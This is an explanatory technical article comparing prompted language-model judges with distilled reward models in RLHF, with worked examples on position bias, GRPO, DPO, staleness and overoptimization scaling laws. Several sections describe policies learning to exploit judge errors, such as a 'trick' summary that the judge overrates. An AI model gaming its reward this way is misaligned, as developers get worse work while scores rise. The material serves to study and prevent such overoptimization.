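# Prompted Language Model Judges and Distilled Reward Models as Sources of Reward

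## Two ways to turn a language model's judgment into a reward

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes a response, a procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the model's parameters are updated to make high-reward responses more likely. For mathematics and code, a short program can supply the reward by checking the answer or running tests. Summaries and advice can't be checked this way, so developers had people compare pairs of responses and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

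A capable language model can make the same comparisons in place of the annotators. Developers can use its judgments to train the policy (the model being trained) in two ways. They can collect the judgments once, before reinforcement learning starts, and use them to train a distilled reward model. Or they can use a prompted judge, a language model given written instructions to score or compare the policy's responses during training, with no separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) calls both methods reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The choice between them may affect how good the policy becomes and how soon it learns to exploit errors in the reward. It also affects what training costs and how easily developers can change the objective.

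A small invented case is enough to follow the machinery. A woman writes on Reddit that her flatmate has paid no rent for two months, that both their names are on the lease, and that she must decide by Friday whether to cover his share or tell the landlord. The policy has to summarize the post, and it has written two candidates:

- Summary A: "Flatmate is two months behind on rent and we're both on the lease. Do I cover him or tell the landlord by Friday?"
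- Summary B: "My flatmate is causing money problems and I'm stressed. Any advice?"

### Labels first, then a reward model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran both routes on Reddit posts of this kind. The distilled route, which goes back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022, starts from pairs of responses. These typically come from the policy as it stands before reinforcement learning. (For summarization, Lee and colleagues took ready-made pairs from an OpenAI dataset of 92,000 comparisons, in which the two summaries often came from different models.)

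The judge then labels each pair. Its prompt contains an introduction to the task, sometimes a few worked examples, the post with the two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and a closing phrase that prompts the judge to choose. Software reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to add up to one. Developers can also first ask the judge to explain which summary is better, then add that explanation to the prompt before reading the probabilities.

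The order of the summaries affects the judge's verdict, which is called position bias. For example, a judge might give Summary A a probability of 0.85 when A comes first, but only 0.55 when A comes second. Lee and colleagues tested three PaLM 2 models by swapping the order of each pair and counting how often the judge chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. The largest model did so for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest model mostly chose the first summary, while the two smaller ones mostly chose the second.

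The remedy is to query the judge in both orders and average the two results. In the example, this gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30. Averaging removes a constant bias towards one position, but it cannot add information the judge didn't provide. If a judge always picks the second summary, the average is 0.50 for every pair, so a reward model cannot learn from these labels which summary is better.

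The reward model is usually itself a language model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To train it on comparisons, developers need a rule that links two such numbers to a preference. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_A)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_A)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_A) - r_\phi(x,y_B)\big),$$

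where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If each label only names a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

Lee and colleagues kept the probabilities as soft labels. With $p$ for the judge's averaged probability that A is better, the loss becomes a cross-entropy:

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

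For $p = 0.70$ this loss is smallest when $r_A - r_B = \log(0.70/0.30) \approx 0.85$, so the reward model learns a moderate gap when the judge moderately prefers A. If the label only named A the winner, training would keep pushing the two scores apart without limit. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so they have no natural zero, and adding 5 to both leaves the loss unchanged.

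Reinforcement learning follows. The policy $\pi_\theta$ writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[(1-\beta)\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting policy $\pi_0$. It penalizes the policy for drifting into odd text that happens to score well. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05.

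The judge is no longer used at this stage. In their main runs, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Large as the judge and trained the reward model from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so a much smaller model provided the reward at every step of training. They describe this as a form of distillation. However, the reward model learned from a fixed set of summaries, while the policy's summaries keep changing, so the reward model can become less accurate, a problem called staleness. One remedy is to collect new labels and retrain the reward model periodically, which takes time.

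### Scoring each response as it appears

On the prompted route the judge scores every rollout, that is, every response the policy produces during training. Lee and colleagues told the judge that it was an expert rater of summaries and asked for a score from 1, meaning awful, to 10, meaning perfect. Again the software reads probabilities. It takes the probability of each possible score, rescales the ten so that they add up to one, and computes the expected score:

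$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x).$$

Suppose the judge gives Summary A a probability of 0.1 for a score of 6, 0.3 for 7, 0.4 for 8 and 0.2 for 9. The weighted average is $s = 0.6 + 2.1 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 7.7$. For Summary B, it gives a probability of 0.2 for a score of 3, 0.5 for 4 and 0.3 for 5, so $s = 4.1$. The last step rescales $s$ from $[1,10]$ to $[-1,1]$. A linear rescaling, $(2s-11)/9$, gives A a reward of 0.49 and B a reward of −0.31. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before, with this number in place of the reward model's output. In trials by Lee and colleagues, using the judge's score directly worked at least as well as using a distilled reward model.

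An expected score can capture differences between summaries that a single printed score would lose. Suppose the judge gives a third summary, C, a probability of 0.2 for a score of 7, 0.5 for 8 and 0.3 for 9. C's most likely score is 8, the same as A's, but its expected score is 8.1, compared with 7.7 for A. The policy can learn from that difference only if the reward preserves it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expectation on a scale from 0 to 9 for this reason.

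The trick works only when the judge spreads its probability over several options. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a judge reasons in writing before its verdict, one answer often gets almost all the probability, because the reasoning has already determined the verdict. If that happened with A and C, both would score 8.

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, and a pairwise judge chooses between two. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) defines both for untrained judges, with pointwise scores sorted into a ranking and pairwise choices combined through votes or a tournament. A pointwise judge never sees two responses side by side, so it has no position bias between candidates. But it must apply one scale consistently to thousands of separate responses, which is hard, at least for people. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Direct Language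 Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that researchers ask human annotators for preferences partly because it is hard to grade how well a response follows human values.

### From scores to updates: GRPO

A reward of 0.49 does not by itself tell the policy whether to write more summaries like A. That depends on what else the policy could have written. Older methods train a further model, the critic, to predict the reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses, often about eight, and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

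$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result is the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response and a negative one lowers it. The size of each step has a limit. Let $\rho$ be the ratio between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability when the policy wrote it. GRPO maximizes the average of

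$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

so that with $\epsilon = 0.2$, for instance, an update gains nothing from making a token in a good response more than 20% likelier than it was. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty.

The table shows the arithmetic for a group of four summaries. Summary D mentions the rent but leaves out the deadline. The last two columns come from a pairwise judge that prefers C to A, A to D and D to B.

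| Summary | Expected score | Rescaled to [−1, 1] | Advantage from scores | Share of comparisons won | Advantage from wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 8.1 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 1 | 1.34 |
| A | 7.7 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| D | 6.1 | 0.13 | −0.25 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| B | 4.1 | −0.31 | −1.52 | 0 | −1.34 |

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, so the advantages depend only on the relative spacing of scores within the group. Rescaling the expected scores to $[-1,1]$ is therefore optional, and it does not matter that a Bradley-Terry reward model has no fixed zero.

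Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise in the judge's scores. Four summaries with expected scores of 7.70, 7.71, 7.72 and 7.73 would receive advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, even though differences of 0.01 may be only noise. Murphy explains that updates are unstable on prompts where all rewards are close together, and describes a variant of GRPO that omits the division.

GRPO needs one number per response, so a pairwise judge's comparisons have to be converted into scores. Liu and colleagues score each response by the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beats, as in the table. The number of comparisons then grows with the square of the group size. Four rollouts require 6 comparisons and eight require 28, or twice as many if the judge compares every pair in both orders. A pointwise judge needs eight calls for eight rollouts.

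Wang and colleagues describe two ways to turn pairwise verdicts into rewards with fewer comparisons. One compares each rollout with a single reference response from the current policy and uses the probability that the rollout wins as its reward. The other compares each rollout with a few fixed anchor responses, so eight rollouts and two anchors need 16 comparisons. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to C, C to D and D to A. Wang and colleagues handle this by asking the judge about each pair several times, taking the majority verdict, and then dropping the weakest verdicts until a consistent ranking remains.

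They also argue that counting wins shows the policy how much better one response is than another, which is only loosely true. In any consistent ranking without ties, the win counts are evenly spaced, so the table gives C the same lead over A as D has over B. The pointwise scores differ by 0.4 points between C and A and by 2.0 between D and B.

### Learning from fresh pairs

A pairwise verdict can also update the policy directly, without first becoming a score. This is online preference optimization, and the version of Guo and colleagues, which they call online AI feedback, is a short loop. The policy writes two responses to a prompt. A prompted judge compares them in both orders, and the averaged result names a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$. The policy takes one step to reduce a loss, and the loop starts again with the changed policy. The usual loss comes from direct preference optimization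 (DPO):

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ in place of the reward model's score, so the reward comes from the policy's own probabilities relative to those of the starting policy. When training starts, the two policies are identical and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose the judge prefers Summary A, and training makes A one and a half times as likely as before and B half as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Guo and colleagues used in their experiments, the expression in brackets is $0.1 \times \log 3 \approx 0.11$ and the loss falls to 0.640. Guo and colleagues treat the sampling and the judge's choice as fixed, so the gradient passes only through the policy's probabilities.

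DPO was originally an offline method. The pairs come from a dataset collected beforehand, often with other models, and the policy never gets feedback on its own responses. The online loop provides that feedback, and human raters preferred its results. A judge that gives scores can be used in a similar loop. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) samples several responses, has the judge score them, and raises the likelihood of each according to a weight calculated from the scores.

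A method is "online" if the responses come from the current policy, whether the judge is prompted or distilled. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, therefore count ordinary RLHF as online, because its reward model scores fresh responses. Some versions of online DPO also get their judgments from a reward model. Guo and colleagues observe that the policy then learns from its own current responses, even though the reward model was trained on old ones.

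### Intermediate forms, and what papers call them

A judge can also be distilled into a distilled generative judge, a smaller language model that learns to reproduce the judge's verdicts as text. Liu and colleagues had the large model gpt-oss-120b score responses from 0 to 9, then used the results to train two kinds of judge from Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. One kind learned to output only the score. The other, a reasoning judge, also learned to reproduce the large model's written reasoning and was then trained further with GRPO. The GRPO reward was $1 - (\hat{s}-s)^2/81$, where $s$ is the large model's score and $\hat{s}$ is the small model's. If the small model gives 6 where the large model gave 8, the reward is 0.95. An output that is not a valid score gets −1.

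A judge can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria that often applies to only one prompt. For the Reddit post, the rubric might require the summary to mention the two months of unpaid rent, the shared lease, the choice she faces and the deadline. The judge can check each item separately, and the reward is then a weighted sum of the results. Alternatively, the judge can receive the rubric in its prompt and give one overall score, as Liu and colleagues did with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b. Both prompted and distilled judges can use reasoning or rubrics.

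The names in the literature do not follow these distinctions. Surveys tend to sort reward models by their output. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) separates "discriminative" models, which produce a score through an added layer, from "generative" ones, which use the language model's next-token predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds a third class, "implicit" rewards, such as the DPO expression above. *GRAM* (2025) uses "generative" for a language model trained to predict which of two responses is better, while *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also includes general models not trained for the task. Liu and colleagues use "LLM-judge" for both reward models and prompted judges.

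What an experiment tested depends on what the developers trained, whose labels they used, and which model they queried during policy training.

| Source of reward | What developers train for judging | Labels | Queried during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled reward model | A model with a numerical output | A judge's verdicts, collected beforehand | The reward model, on every rollout |
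| Periodically retrained reward model | The same, in several rounds | A judge's verdicts on recent rollouts | The reward model; the judge between rounds |
| Distilled generative judge | A smaller language model | A stronger judge's scores, with or without its reasoning | The smaller model, on every rollout or pair |
| Prompted judge, pointwise | Nothing | None | The judge, on every rollout |
| Prompted judge, pairwise | Nothing | None | The judge, on pairs of fresh rollouts |

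Liu and colleagues call their score-only model a judge, and like a prompted judge, it reads a prompt and answers with a digit. But it was trained on verdicts that a stronger model had already given on other models' responses, and it stays fixed while the policy changes. The behavior of a policy trained against it is therefore evidence about distillation.

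## What theory says about a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes

A distilled reward model can fail to reproduce the judge, and the judge itself can be mistaken. Write $r^*(x,y)$ for the score that a response deserves by the developers' real objective, $J(x,y)$ for the judge's score and $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the distilled model's, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The error in the reward then splits into two parts:

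$$r_\phi - r^* = \underbrace{(r_\phi - J)}_{\text{distillation error}} + \underbrace{(J - r^*)}_{\text{judge's error}}.$$

Suppose a summary of the flatmate post deserves 0.5, the judge would give it 0.6, and the reward model gives it 0.9. The total error is 0.4, of which 0.3 comes from distillation and 0.1 from the judge. Developers who query the judge during training remove the 0.3 and keep the 0.1. (The two parts can also have opposite signs. If the reward model had given 0.5, its mistake would have cancelled the judge's, and querying the judge would have made the reward worse. Developers can't count on that, because the reward model learns only from the judge's labels.)

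### How far the distillation error can grow

Staleness is growth in the first part. Let $D_{\text{old}}$ be the distribution of the responses in the reward model's training data, and $D_{\text{new}}$ that of the current policy's responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound on the resulting error for any target reward. Here the target is the judge's score, so let $e = r_\phi - J$. Let $w = D_{\text{new}}/D_{\text{old}}$ be the number of times likelier a response is now than it was in the training data. An average over new responses equals a weighted average over old ones, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product:

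$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^2]}.$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ between the two distributions is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over old responses. Since $w$ averages 1 there, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w^2] = 1+\chi^2$, which gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^2]}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

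The first factor is the root-mean-square error on the old responses, and the second measures how far the policy has moved. With an error of 0.1 and a divergence of 24, the bound is $0.1 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.5$, or half the scale.

The following example reaches this bound. Suppose the reward model matches the judge exactly on 96% of the old responses and overrates the other 4% by 0.5. Its root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.25} = 0.1$. If training pushes the policy to write only the overrated responses, each 25 times as likely as before, then $1+\chi^2 = 0.04 \times 25^2 = 25$ and the mean error is 0.5. But if the reward model had overrated every old response by 0.1, the same shift would have left the mean error at 0.1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a constant error would not have affected training.

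The bound therefore describes the worst case and is not a forecast. It also quickly becomes useless, because $1+\chi^2$ is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old, measured in nats. On a scale from 0 to 1, no error can exceed 1, so for a reward model with an error of 0.1 the bound is uninformative once $\chi^2$ reaches 99, which happens at 4.6 nats or earlier. The worst case is still a particular concern because training raises the probability of responses with high rewards, including overrated ones.

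*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on the old policy's responses can leave the reward model wrong for the new policy. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent the labeler's preferences exactly, so it fits them best where its training data are densest. For example, suppose a reward model can only fit a straight line from length to score, while the judge's scores rise with length up to 40 words and then fall. If the old policy writes summaries of 15 to 30 words, the best line slopes upward however many labels there are, and an 80-word summary will score above a 40-word one. Real reward models are far more flexible, but the assumption is plausible when a small model has to imitate a much larger judge. Lee and colleagues used such a pairing in their main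 runs. In another comparison, raters preferred a policy scored directly by the judge 60% of the time, which Lee and colleagues attribute partly to staleness.

### Why a prompted judge can still be exploited

A prompted judge has no distillation error that could grow as the policy changes, but a judge that is accurate on the old policy's responses can still be much less accurate on the new policy's. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument does not depend on $r_\phi$ being trained, so the same inequality holds with $J - r^*$ in place of $e$.

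Optimization makes this likelier. The objective from the previous section, reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, has a known best policy:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1-\beta}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big).$$

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyzes RLHF as exponential tilting, which multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential function of its reward. It shows that this tilting can amplify a mismatch between the reward and true quality. A hypothetical starting policy illustrates the size of the effect. The policy writes plain summaries, good ones and, once in 10,000 times, a summary with a trick that the judge wrongly gives full marks.

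| Kind of summary | Judge's score | Deserved score | Starting share | Best policy's share, β = 0.1 | Best policy's share, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 90% | 59.0% | 6.3% |
| Good | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9.99% | 39.6% | 31.2% |
| Trick | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 62.5% |

The judge is right on 9,999 of every 10,000 summaries from the starting policy, so it would pass almost any test of static agreement. Optimizing against it with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the average deserved score from 0.42 to 0.47. With the same judge and $\beta = 0.05$, the judge's average score doubles to 0.84, but the average deserved score falls to 0.28.

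Real training may stop well short of this optimum, and the policy has to produce the trick by chance before it can learn it. If one rollout in 10,000 uses the trick, a policy sampling eight rollouts per prompt needs about 1,250 prompts on average to produce it. Policies have found such tricks against real judges.

### The overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton; preprint 2022, conference 2023) measured how the damage grows with the amount of optimization, using models from the GPT-3 generation. Human labels would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized against the smaller models, and checked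 the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty weight above, and best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold score peaks at 3.1 when $d \approx 10.3$ and falls to 2.0 by $d = 20$.

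They attribute the two constants to different failures. They associate $\alpha$ with noise in the reward. If the reward equals true quality plus independent random noise, selecting for high reward selects partly for noise, in proportion to the variances. For example, if quality has a variance of 1 and the noise 0.25, only 80% of any gain in reward is a gain in quality. This slows improvement but never reverses it. The reversal comes mostly from $\beta$, which they associate with responses unlike the training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty did no better than stopping early. The size of the policy hardly mattered. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

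In this setup the gold model both supplies the labels and defines success, so the judge's error is zero by construction and the curves show only distillation error. The main limitation Gao and colleagues list is that the setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend. If they had optimized against the gold model directly, they could not have observed any overoptimization.

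The decline can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

### How much the amount of preference data matters

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. If developers train the reward model on $M$ comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

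$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The argument treats training as a search for the best response in a set. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about the rest. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ random responses lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, so the labels can support a gain of at most that order. The KL budget $K$ also limits the gain, to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues prove both limits and construct procedures that come within a constant factor of them. Developers should therefore increase $K$ in proportion to $\log M$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

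The test used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold reward model. It labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. The researchers trained Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They evaluated each model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimization against it.

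A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variance in these peaks with noise-free labels and 95–96% with noisy ones. A straight line in $M$ explained less than 60%. The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because with the smallest reward model, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, and slightly better on noisy labels.

As the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.53 to 3.55. If the curve held far beyond the tested range, a second increase of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A prompted judge has no such ceiling because it can score every new response, so only $K$ limits the gain. This conclusion depends on the formula's assumption that the judge is the gold standard. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training one. This approximates the best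 policy under a KL penalty but leaves out whatever happens during training.

### The theoretical case for distillation

The arguments so far favor querying the judge. The first argument for distillation is that judges are not always consistent. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, reran the same judge on the same input with ordinary random sampling, and 6–9% of the verdicts flipped.

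When a prompted judge's verdict changes between runs, the policy's reward changes with it. A distilled model learns from many verdicts, so if the judge prefers one kind of summary to another in 90 runs out of 100, the model learns a score gap that matches this share and reproduces it every time. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), a teacher's soft labels vary less than raw ones, which reduces overfitting, but the student takes on any bias the teacher has. In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), students trained on a teacher's somewhat inaccurate probabilities could still outperform students trained on labels that only name the right answer. Distillation should help most where labels are worst, since *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) found in image classifiers that the student's lead over its teacher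 grew with the share of corrupted labels.

A distilled reward model gives the same response the same score every time, which makes training more efficient but offers little protection against exploitation. When a judge's noise is independent on each call, no feature of the response predicts it, so it averages out over many rollouts and the policy cannot learn to exploit it. The policy can learn to exploit a distilled model's errors, because the model consistently overrates some responses.

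Developers can also reduce the noise without distillation by querying the judge several times and averaging the scores. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found that small judges gained most from this. Averaging four independent calls cuts the variance to a quarter but quadruples the price of judging every rollout, whereas developers pay for a distilled model's labels only once. Neither approach removes mistakes that a judge makes consistently, and using several different judges may not help much either. In *OSReward*, strong judges tended to fail on the same hard cases, and a majority vote of the best three beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point.

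The second theoretical advantage is finer scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to score responses from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave identical scores to 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. When the same model compared pairs side by side, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on a matched set. Among pairs where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels favored one response, the direct comparison almost always picked a winner, and 78.5% of those picks were correct. The judge could detect differences that its scores did not show. A reward model trained on its pairwise verdicts outputs a continuous number, so it would rarely tie, and it could preserve some of those differences without the need to compare rollouts during training.

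Ties matter because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that combines a judge's score with a test of whether a plan works. It proves that if the judge gives every rollout in a group the same score, the ranking depends on the test alone. It also argues that a trained reward model can do better. However, that model was trained on sound and deliberately damaged reasoning about the same problem, so its advantage may not carry over to a model distilled from ordinary verdicts.

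A prompted judge can also give finer scores if the prompt asks for them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared prompted judges that answered true or false with judges that gave ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings, but the policies trained on them scored higher in only 10 of 16 comparisons. The expected scores described earlier also reduce ties when the judge spreads its probability over several answers. A distilled model that never ties will give different scores even to responses between which the judge had no real preference, and GRPO then magnifies that noise.

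### What periodic retraining repairs

Periodically retraining the reward model on fresh labels closes the gap between old and new responses. In the bound, the current policy's responses become the new $D_{\text{old}}$, so $\chi^2$ starts again near zero. New labels can also cover new prompts, which add to the divergence as new responses do.

Gao and colleagues derive the benefit from their curve. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances add up. The final gold score is

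$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\, d\log k.$$

With the invented values used before, at $d = 20$, the final score is 2.0 after one round, 6.2 after two and 10.3 after four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further round adds less. The formula must fail for very large $k$, since it would otherwise imply unlimited gains. The $\alpha$ term stays the same, so retraining does not change how strongly the policy selects for noise.

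Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with small models, again using a larger reward model as the gold standard. Overoptimization fell from round to round, but some remained at the end, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. That fits the theory, because a reward model trained only on the latest responses may misjudge earlier ones, and the policy can drift back toward them. A new reward model also does not undo what the policy has already learned, so policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. Restarting from the original policy was safer but limited how much each round could optimize the policy.

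Developers can retrain the reward model more often, or retrain it without collecting new labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates a reward model at every training iteration, before it scores the new outputs. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain on the old pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to write. This improved the final policy in their summarization and chatbot experiments. The method depends on the old data containing enough relevant pairs. In the earlier example, where the policy moved into 4% of its former range, both responses fall within that 4% in only 0.16% of random pairs. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons would contain about 160 such pairs, each with a weight of 625.

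None of these methods corrects the judge's own errors, and fresh labels can pass them on to the reward model. In the trick summary example, 100,000 pairs from the starting policy would include only about 20 summaries with the trick, so a reward model trained on them might never learn that the judge gives it full marks. Once the trick is common, a new round of labeling adds thousands of summaries that use it and get full marks, and the retrained model learns to reward it. More frequent retraining brings the reward closer to the judge's, including its mistakes.

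## How closely distilled models reproduce the judge that labeled their data

The distillation error from the previous section, $r_\phi - J$, is fairly easy to measure on a fixed set of responses. Developers set some responses aside, have the judge label them, and check how often the distilled model (the student) gives the same verdict. Lee et al. and Liu et al. both report tests of their students on fixed sets of responses. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained students to judge short stories (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*). Xie, Zhao et al. (2026) trained small classifiers to check science answers against rubrics (*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

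| Study | Judge that supplied the labels | Student | Training labels | Measure of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large or Extra-Small | PaLM 2 Extra-Small with a numerical output | Most of 92,000 pairs of summaries; over 40,000 pairs for each of two dialogue tasks | Share of held-out pairs on which student and people prefer the same response |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3, 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, writing a score | About 164,000 scored responses | Krippendorff's alpha on 738 responses |
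| Raychev and colleagues | A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, writing a verdict | 21,827 pairs of stories | Share of 1,000 pairs with the same verdict |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4o | A linear classifier on a frozen Qwen3 model, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Verdicts on two responses to each of 1,000 science questions | Macro-F1 on 300 further questions |

The four measures use different scales, so a score of 85 in one study can't be compared directly with 85 in another.

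### Agreement with people

Lee and colleagues did not compare the reward model with its judge directly. They compared each of them with human annotators.

| Task | Judge | Reward model trained on the judge's labels | Reward model trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% |

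The distilled reward models score 1 to 4 points below their judge, but the two columns come from different pairs. The judge's figures come from a sample of the training data. For summaries, that sample contained only pairs on which the annotator was confident, which are presumably easier. The reward models' figures come from a separate holdout set, for which Lee and colleagues mention no such filter, so the true loss on summaries may be smaller than 3.8 points. Human annotators of the summary dataset agree with one another only about 73–77% of the time, which puts the practical ceiling for these figures well below 100%.

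Two other students agreed with people more often than their judges did. PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with people on 62.7% of pairs, and the reward model trained on its labels agreed on 66.4%. When PaLM 2 Large was asked only which summary was better, it agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs, and its student agreed on 77.9%. These comparisons have the same mismatch between test sets, but here it should favor the judge. Averaging over noisy labels could explain the result, at least for PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which chose by position in 56% of pairs.

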